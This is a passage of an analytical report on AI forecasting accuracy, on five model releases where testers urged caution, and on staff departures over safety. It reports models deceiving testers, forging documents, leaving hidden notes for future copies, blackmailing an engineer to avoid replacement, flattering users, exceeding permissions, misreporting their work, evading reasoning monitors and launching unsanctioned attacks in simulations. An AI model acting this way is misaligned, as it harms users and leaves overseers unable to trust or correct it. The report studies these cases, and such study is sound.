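The panel's longer forecasts are mostly untested. In the same survey, the institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Since the experts left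 a 20% chance that it won't happen this century, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares when AI forecasters expected AGI to arrive. Only one of them moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If forecasters used all the information they had, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision. The shared shift in 2026 could mean that they had been underreacting to evidence, or only that they had all seen the same surprising results.

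### How much AI would help

A model can pass a difficult test without saving a programmer any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

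The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. That estimate is imprecise because the study had only 16 participants, but METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which is far from the 20% saving the programmers believed in.

Outsiders' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, predicted 38%. Both groups had read a detailed description of the study and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. Builder optimism can't fully explain these errors, since the economists don't build AI.

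The programmers worked on mature projects that they knew well and that had strict standards for new code, so AI had less room to help than it would have on a simple or unfamiliar task. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

The slowdown may not have lasted. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

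Suppose all of a programmer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps half of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the experiment, only one submitted task in three benefits, and the measured saving is about 17%.

Self-reports are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, who typically said AI made them three times as fast. They thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, like building a dashboard that nobody urgently needs. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated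 that seven METR technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but treated this as a soft upper bound on the true benefit. AI probably does speed up experienced programmers now, but none of these studies can establish by how much.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to a sample of US adults. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose their jobs. The two groups differed mainly over how quickly AI would improve and how much time it would save.

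The 91% is a share of people, so it is weak evidence of how sure each of them was. If every employee thought the discovery 60% likely, all of them might say they expected it. The two surveys also differed in method. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 members of the public could answer "don't know", and the researchers left out the 12 to 21% who did so on any question. The 1,334 employees had no such option, though they could skip questions.

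Anthropic's staff already look closer to the truth about the discovery itself. Less than a month after they answered, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, and the problem is important enough that solving it is arguably a Nobel-level achievement. When pollsters repeated the questions with other US adults later in September, 44% expected such a discovery by 2030.

The staff's estimates of how useful AI is deserve more doubt. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth of the US economy in 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for US adults. Beliefs about time savings explained more of that gap than any other belief, and METR's trial suggests that people judge their own time savings badly.

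Anthropic's staff may also save more time with AI than most people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now produces more code per person, and that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But people still have to check what the agents produce, and reading all of it would take even non-technical employees half of their working week.

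### Predictions with a date

Company leaders seldom give probabilities, but some of their predictions have dates. In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The six months ended in September 2025. If "the code" meant all code written worldwide, the prediction was almost certainly wrong. Several months later, METR estimated that Claude Code made about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That figure leaves out other AI tools and AI-generated code that programmers submitted as their own, but for the prediction to be right, those would have had to account for nearly all the rest. AI does now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so Amodei was closer to right about companies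 like his own, but he hadn't limited the claim to them. The twelve-month prediction can't be marked wrong, because he said only that it "may" happen.

In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and warned that the company might fail completely. He gave no probability, so missing the target would not have been a forecasting error. The announcement also included no test of what counts as an intern. In the month of the deadline, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, which is far beyond what anyone expects of an intern. But a mathematical proof is not evidence that the agents can take a vague request, do an ordinary week's work and report honestly on what went wrong, as a good intern can. Anthropic's jailbreak target was easier to score because it specified the results that the new method had to match.

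Anthropic made a bolder prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected AI systems to match or exceed Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That period isn't over, but the recent results in mathematics support the prediction for that one discipline. The institute's panel doesn't expect AI to meet its standard for AGI, which differs from Anthropic's, until around 2050.

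A few famous predictions aren't enough to judge how accurate these leaders are in general. Journalists tend to repeat the boldest claims, so a fair score would have to count every dated prediction a leader has made, including the dull ones that came true.

### Whether it would cause harm

Outsiders can score a forecast of harm only if it specifies an event, a deadline and a probability. For example, a company might give a 1% chance that criminals will use its new model in a cyberattack costing more than $100 million within a year of release. Anthropic has judged severe, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely" without giving a percentage. Some researchers have given personal estimates of the chance of human extinction, but nobody would be alive to check them if it happened.

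Even precise probabilities would be hard to grade. In the earlier worked example, the builder put the chance of serious harm from a release at 0.5% and the forecaster put it at 2%. Suppose the company makes ten releases, each with the same independent risk, and none causes harm. That is what the builder expected, but it would also happen 82% of the time if the forecaster were right. The evidence favours the builder by a factor of only

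(0.995 / 0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 1.16.

Someone who initially trusted the two estimates equally should now be about 54% confident in the builder's. Reaching 95% would take nearly 200 harmless releases. A disaster on the first release would make the same person 80% confident in the forecaster's, but companies can't sensibly settle the question that way.

A new model may also have abilities that the last one lacked, so a long run of harmless releases is weaker evidence about the next one than the calculation suggests. Harm can go unnoticed or be hard to attribute to a model, since an attacker who used one might have succeeded without it.

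Warnings can also change the outcome. If a forecaster says that a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the company may respond by adding a safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.2%. When nothing happens, the warning may look exaggerated even if it was correct and useful. The forecaster could give separate probabilities for release with and without the safeguard, but nobody will see the outcome of the option the company rejects. For the same reason, builders can't prove that their safeguard prevented a disaster, since there might not have been one without it.

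The 2022 tournament offers little support for using accuracy on other subjects to decide whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may also have underestimated its dangers, but that depends on whether greater ability brings greater danger and whether safeguards improve as quickly as the models do.

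Companies could learn more by forecasting smaller problems that happen often, such as whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak in a model's first month, or how many times its agents will exceed their permissions. With fifty such forecasts a year, a company could check how well calibrated its product and safety staff are on the same questions. Good calibration on common problems would still be weak evidence that staff can forecast a catastrophe unlike any of them.

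Professional forecasters have so far erred mainly by underestimating AI's abilities, especially in mathematics. Builders have overestimated how useful AI would be and how soon advances would come, and many outsiders also overestimated its usefulness. The evidence that outsiders expected progress to be slower than it was is stronger than the evidence that builders were accurate, because few builders made numerical forecasts that could be scored. When the two groups disagree about a release, the builders' view of what the next model will be able to do therefore deserves serious weight, but builders have no special authority on whether the model is safe to release.

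## What happened when testers or forecasters urged caution before a release?

Companies seldom publish the doubts that staff and advisers raise before a release. But for five releases planned between 2023 and 2026, outsiders can piece together who urged caution, what evidence supported going ahead, and what the company did next.

### GPT-4, March 2023

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI worried that the launch would push other companies to work faster and lower their safety standards, which it called "acceleration risk". It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked how the launch's timing and publicity, and the way OpenAI sold the model, would affect measurable signs of acceleration. OpenAI reported in the system card of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the changes the forecasters expected to reduce acceleration included waiting another six months and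 publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting the extra six months. It had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because of the same worry about racing. That work helped make GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also doubted that quiet publicity would achieve much, because recent launches had shown that it has limited effect when a product offers new abilities that are easy to try. It said the launch balanced reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from how people used the model.

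Most of this evidence doesn't address the question OpenAI asked the forecasters. Safety training makes a model less likely to help someone do harm, but a polite, reliable model may provoke rivals at least as much as a rude one. OpenAI gave no specific reason to doubt that a longer delay would reduce racing, though it called its method of forecasting acceleration experimental.

The forecasters had predicted what a delay would do, which is different from recommending one. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that the launch would lead a rival to rush out an unsafe model, and that waiting six months would cut this to 25%. Waiting would be worthwhile only if that outcome were more than 20 times as bad as the delay. If waiting cut the chance to 10%, the outcome would need to be only more than five times as bad. OpenAI published the direction of the predicted effect but not its size, so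 readers can't tell whether the company went against a strong warning or a weak one.

Nobody can score the forecasts either. Rivals released their own models during 2023, but it is impossible to know how much GPT-4 hurried them or what a September launch would have changed.

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether early versions could copy themselves to other computers and acquire money and other resources without help. They were ineffective at it. But ARC couldn't train the model further for the task, and it never had access to the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the early versions. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of these abilities would require ARC to test the final version and do its own training, and it released the model before that happened.

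### GPT-4o, May 2024

A year later OpenAI had formal rules for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply them. In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter spoke to the newspaper anonymously. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. One of the three said the company had planned it "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

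Many of the employees who objected expected the model to pass. They complained that leaders had treated the tests as a formality. That complaint would have been fair even if the model was harmless, because a test can influence a release only if the company is willing to change its plans when the result is bad.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names more than 80 red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The list supports the claim of extensive outside testing, but it doesn't show how long each person had or which version they tested.

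A representative of the team that ran the catastrophe tests told the Post that he had realised in April that time would be short. He had agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and said the team felt afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

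The fallback plan answers part of the criticism well, because OpenAI could have kept its date without shipping the new version. Hiring more evaluators also helps. Suppose one in every thousand attempts to get dangerous help from a model succeeds. Making 3,000 attempts instead of 500 raises testers' chance of seeing the problem at least once from 39% to 95%, and with enough people a company can make 3,000 attempts in a week.

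Adding testers speeds up the tests more than it speeds up the work of finding out what caused a strange result and deciding how much it matters. The team had to warn the company's safety advisers that they would have limited time to analyse the results. A week may therefore have been long enough to run the tests but too short to deal with a surprise. The advisers would also have had to raise any alarm after the company had committed to a date. If mindset theory is right, people are less open to bad news once they have made such a commitment.

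OpenAI launched on schedule, and the Post's sources didn't say the model had failed any test. Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. No one knows whether a longer test would have found anything, so the case is evidence about how OpenAI made the decision but only weak evidence about whether the decision was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one of several updates to GPT-4o after its release made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

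OpenAI trains its models by having them respond to prompts, scoring the responses with a set of reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy.

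Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares the responses of a small number of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no sycophancy test.

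The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers had a feeling they couldn't fully explain. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and the test also measured users' approval. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both. The testers' judgement was more independent evidence, since they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles for how it should behave.

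Even so, a company can't stop every release that makes someone uneasy. It needs to know how often such feelings turn out to be right. Suppose an update has passed its automated tests, and that 5% of such updates still have a serious fault. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

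The chance of a fault is about 3% when the testers are not uneasy and about one in seven when they are. If holding an update for a week does 1 unit of harm, and holding a faulty one prevents 20 units, OpenAI should hold any update with more than a 5% chance of a fault. It should therefore listen to the testers when they are uneasy, even though about six in seven of their warnings would be false alarms.

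To use this reasoning, a company has to record each tester's doubts before launch and check them against what happens. Building a good record from major updates alone would take years. OpenAI, for example, released only five for GPT-4o in its first year.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and staff changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

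OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". When OpenAI published the longer account on 2 May, Willison (2025) welcomed it and compared it to a good report on a computer outage.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. But more time might not have helped if staff had spent it running the same tests. They needed a test for sycophancy, or a rule that paused the launch while someone investigated an unexplained doubt.

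OpenAI said it would treat deception, hallucination (confidently stating things that are false), and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, and they had not blocked launches.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

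While training Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI models, to test an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write programs that spread themselves between computers. When testers asked what it had done, it sometimes lied again.

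Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally" because of how often it deceived people when deception would help it reach a goal. But Apollo also thought that the snapshot's schemes would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It thought this happened mainly because the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made it hard to judge the risk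 in real use. It still described the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 as "highly concerning".

When staff investigated, they found that they had accidentally left out one training stage's only dataset with harmful system prompts. They didn't think this was the only cause, and they changed the training in several ways. Early snapshots had nearly always complied when a system prompt told them to sell sham medical products through an advice app. The final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

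Anthropic then released the final model without commissioning Apollo's tests again. It believed the model would now behave roughly like other released models in such situations. It based this largely on an automated audit, in which another AI model invents scenarios and plays the user. Staff checked whether Claude had noticed that the scenarios were fake and found possible signs in only 5 of 414 transcripts. That is reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

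Other results in the system card are harder to reconcile with "roughly in line". In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had arranged the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs. It did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic argued that such behaviour was hard to provoke and didn't appear in ordinary use.

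Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, decided which safeguards the release needed. One internal team had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and another had independently criticised that team's report. The two executives couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a biological or similar weapon, so they applied stricter protections than for any earlier model. Anthropic examined the model's honesty separately, in an assessment it was trying for the first time.

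On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a "strange choice" to receive such advice and then not hire Apollo to test the final model. The criticism is fair, because the most direct way to check a repair is to repeat the test that found the fault, with some new scenarios in case the changes worked only on the old ones. But Apollo's advice was about the snapshot, which Anthropic never released. Apollo's warning led to a changed model, or at least reinforced the case for changes that Anthropic's own findings already showed were needed.

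### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI had already slowed the release of one Astra model in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by two other models, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially at completing tasks without human help.

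On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch of its newest AI model, which the company confirmed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it had also been willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them first.

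Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that Jain told the Journal the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't identify. The model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting its work to users. These faults make each other worse, because people can undo the damage and correct an agent that exceeds its permissions if it reports honestly what it did, but they may never find out if it also misreports its work.

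OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that no private company should make it alone. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a company that holds back can lose customers to one that doesn't. Jackson also noted that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during development, and seemed to have waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wanted governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

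Such a system would add a second veto, since a company could still withhold a model that a regulator had approved. It would help most when a company wants to release a dangerous model. It would also delay some safe models, and a regulator would need enough skilled staff to judge the evidence. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can sometimes stop itself, but it is little evidence of how often companies fail to do so.

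Jackson also cites evidence about the standard OpenAI was using. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and had sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real. Some of OpenAI's own results had been more encouraging. The company had found the model more responsible than GPT-5.6 Sol in browsing and workplace settings, and much harder to hijack with instructions hidden in web pages and files.

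A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would stop standards from slipping, but it would also allow any fault the last model had. It could even give a company a reason to be lenient with one model, because that would make the next one easier to approve.

OpenAI had cancelled the launch, but Jackson reported that it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did reach customers, as the price comparison in Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) shows. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Customers therefore got a new Astra between two and a half and seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned, depending on the original launch date in October.

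The new model was no less capable of harm. OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and also "High" for the ability to improve AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Its behaviour was only partly better. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions. According to Mowshowitz's review of the company's system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card also reported that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was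 sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short in two areas, staying within scope and reporting honestly. Its successor improved on the first but had mixed results on the second. OpenAI evidently didn't require a new model to match its predecessor on every test. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell how much the model improved in those 50 days or how close the cancelled version came to passing.

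### Why some warnings changed the release

| Release | Who urged caution | What the company did | How the warning became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside forecasters | Launched without the extra delay | OpenAI's system card, at launch |
| GPT-4o | Safety staff | Launched on the planned date | Anonymous sources, two months later |
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers | Launched, then withdrew it within days | OpenAI's second account, a week later |
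| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research | Changed the model, then launched | Anthropic's system card, at launch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety evaluators | Cancelled the launch | Newspaper report, before the planned launch |

Warnings may have been more persuasive when they identified a specific fault in the model. Apollo and OpenAI's evaluators had both compared a new model with earlier ones and found it worse, which gave managers something to repair and a way to recognise improvement. The testers whose unease OpenAI overruled in 2025 couldn't offer this unless someone turned their feeling that something was slightly off into a test. The GPT-4 forecasters couldn't offer it either, because their warning was about how other companies would react. OpenAI launched GPT-4 despite their quantitative predictions, so numbers alone don't explain why it stopped a model with poor test scores in 2026.

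The Astra decision fits OpenAI's promise, made 17 months earlier, to let problems such as deception block a launch. The harder part of that promise was to stop a release on a tester's judgement when the measurements look good, and the Astra decision doesn't show whether OpenAI would do that.

Fixed release dates mattered less when the company had another model to sell. OpenAI could abandon its October date for GPT-6.1 Astra partly because GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old. In 2024, it had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready in case the tests went badly. Preparing an alternative before testing starts makes it easier for a company to act on bad results, because it will still have something to launch, and may make it easier for testers to report them.

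The harm from a mistake also depends on whether the company can reverse it. In the earlier worked example, waiting meant a loss of 10 units, and a release could cause a loss of 1,000. If the larger loss built up evenly over a year, and the company could notice the problem and withdraw the model after five days, the loss would be only about 14 units. Releasing would then be the better choice at any probability of harm below 73%, instead of below 1%. OpenAI's decision to ship the sycophantic update was therefore more defensible than a decision to ship a model that might help someone make a weapon.

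But the update probably harmed some users more than others. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and some of them asked it for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old version couldn't undo a decision that someone had made over the weekend because the model encouraged it. The GPT-4 forecasters worried that a release would speed up rivals, which would have been even harder to reverse because OpenAI could withdraw its own model but couldn't make other companies slow down again.

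Public scrutiny had also increased by the time of the Astra decision. Few people outside OpenAI could have known about the forecasters' predictions before GPT-4's launch or the compressed testing in 2024. GPT-6.1 Astra came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, and the company had just said it would temporarily halt some training. Another misbehaving model would have done unusual harm to its reputation. Jackson considered the suspicion that OpenAI had staged the cancellation for publicity, and noted that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. The stronger doubt is whether OpenAI would have made the same choice in a quieter year, which a single case can't settle.

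### What selective disclosure hides

These five warnings became public because a company chose to describe them, an employee talked to a journalist, or something went visibly wrong. Warnings that managers quietly overruled with no harm afterwards are mostly missing, as are many that managers accepted before anyone outside knew a release was coming.

The missing cases could make testers look more accurate than they are. Suppose a company receives 100 warnings, 20 correct and 80 false alarms, and overrules half of each kind. Outsiders hear about all 10 correct warnings that it overruled, because trouble follows, but about only one in ten of the other 90. They would learn of 19 warnings, about 11 of them correct, so testers would seem to be right 58% of the time instead of 20%.

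Disclosure by the company can bias the picture the other way. A system card appears when a model is ready to launch, so a warning in it usually comes with an explanation of how the company dealt with the problem. Anthropic's readers learned about Apollo's advice, the omitted dataset and the repairs all at the same time, after the decision had been made and it was too late to object. OpenAI's readers learned only after GPT-4 was out that forecasters had expected that delaying it further would reduce acceleration.

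The companies that disclose the most can look the most dangerous. When Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, Axios put the results in its headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), and pressed the company about them. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for publishing such documents late or not at all. Readers can't tell whether those companies' models schemed less or whether nobody had tested for scheming and published the results. The forum commenter who criticised Anthropic for not rehiring Apollo thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable steps to reduce them.

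A company could reduce these biases by publishing three numbers for every major model, including those it never released: how many testers or advisers recommended delay, how many of those recommendations it followed, and how many of the problems they predicted later appeared. Outsiders could then compare the warnings that came true with the false alarms. The numbers would be reliable only if staff recorded their objections before the decision and someone outside the company could check the list, since managers could otherwise decide afterwards what had counted as a warning.

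## Why do people leave over the balance between speed and caution?

Employees who lose an argument about a release can keep arguing or leave. In a 1970 book, Albert Hirschman, the economist who proposed the hiding hand, called arguing "voice" and leaving "exit". Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could easily go elsewhere. But when leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and managers no longer hear their complaints. Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where businesses that might have demanded better railways sent their goods by lorry instead, and the railways stayed bad. Loyalty, his third term, keeps people arguing for longer before they leave.

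Many people who leave AI companies voice their concerns as they leave, because journalists pay attention when someone resigns. The press often treats these departures as a single trend, although people leave for different reasons. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covered four departures from one week in February. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" but didn't specify why he was leaving. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, which could be a criticism of Anthropic or a remark about working life anywhere.

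Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put adverts in ChatGPT, which she thought would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI says it will label the adverts and won't let them influence answers. The other two were co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Tech Brew (2026), they said goodbye on friendly terms, though Musk implied that their leaving was his decision. Of the four, only Hitzig made a specific complaint about her employer, and it was about advertising, not the release of a dangerous model.

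### Leaving to build something else

Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Some of them had helped build GPT-3. They expected larger models to be far more capable, but they wanted a company that gave safety more weight. Dario Amodei has since denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was the reason they left. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

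Their departure removed some of OpenAI's most senior internal critics and gave it a strong competitor. Researchers who later lost patience with OpenAI had somewhere else to go, which may have given its managers a reason to treat them better. But both companies also had a new reason to hurry. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been more careful if the founders had stayed.

Builders also leave when a company is too cautious for them. At Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a chatbot, later called LaMDA, and pressed the company to let the public use it. Managers refused because they thought it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. A year later, OpenAI's ChatGPT showed how many people wanted a chatbot. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to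 license Character.AI's technology, and both men rejoined Google as part of the deal.

The price suggests that Google had undervalued them, but not that it should have released their chatbot in 2021. Two months after the deal, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that a chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle that case and several others. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, but the lawsuits concerned the safety of a product much like the one Google had held back. Google's caution delayed its own chatbot but didn't keep the technology from the public, because the people who knew how to build it could build it elsewhere.

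### Losing the argument at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI promised that over those four years the team would get 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. According to later press reports, the team received 1 to 2%.

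The two figures may not measure the same thing. If OpenAI's computing power grew from 100 units a year in July 2023 to 300 units a year, 20 units a year would be about 7% of the new total. If the company meant 20 units in total, spread over four years, the team would get five a year, or 1.7%. The reported share is therefore far below what most people would have understood by the promise, but it might fit a very narrow reading. Because OpenAI gave no yearly amounts, the team had no clear way to show that it was getting less than it was promised.

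Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. His case follows Hirschman's sequence closely, since he argued internally until he no longer thought it would work. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI disbanded his team the same month.

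Leike's colleagues gave different accounts. Sutskever, who had left days earlier, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, left for Anthropic in August and said that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason. People may be polite about a former employer, but that alone doesn't show that either man privately agreed with Leike.

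### Leaving to speak more freely

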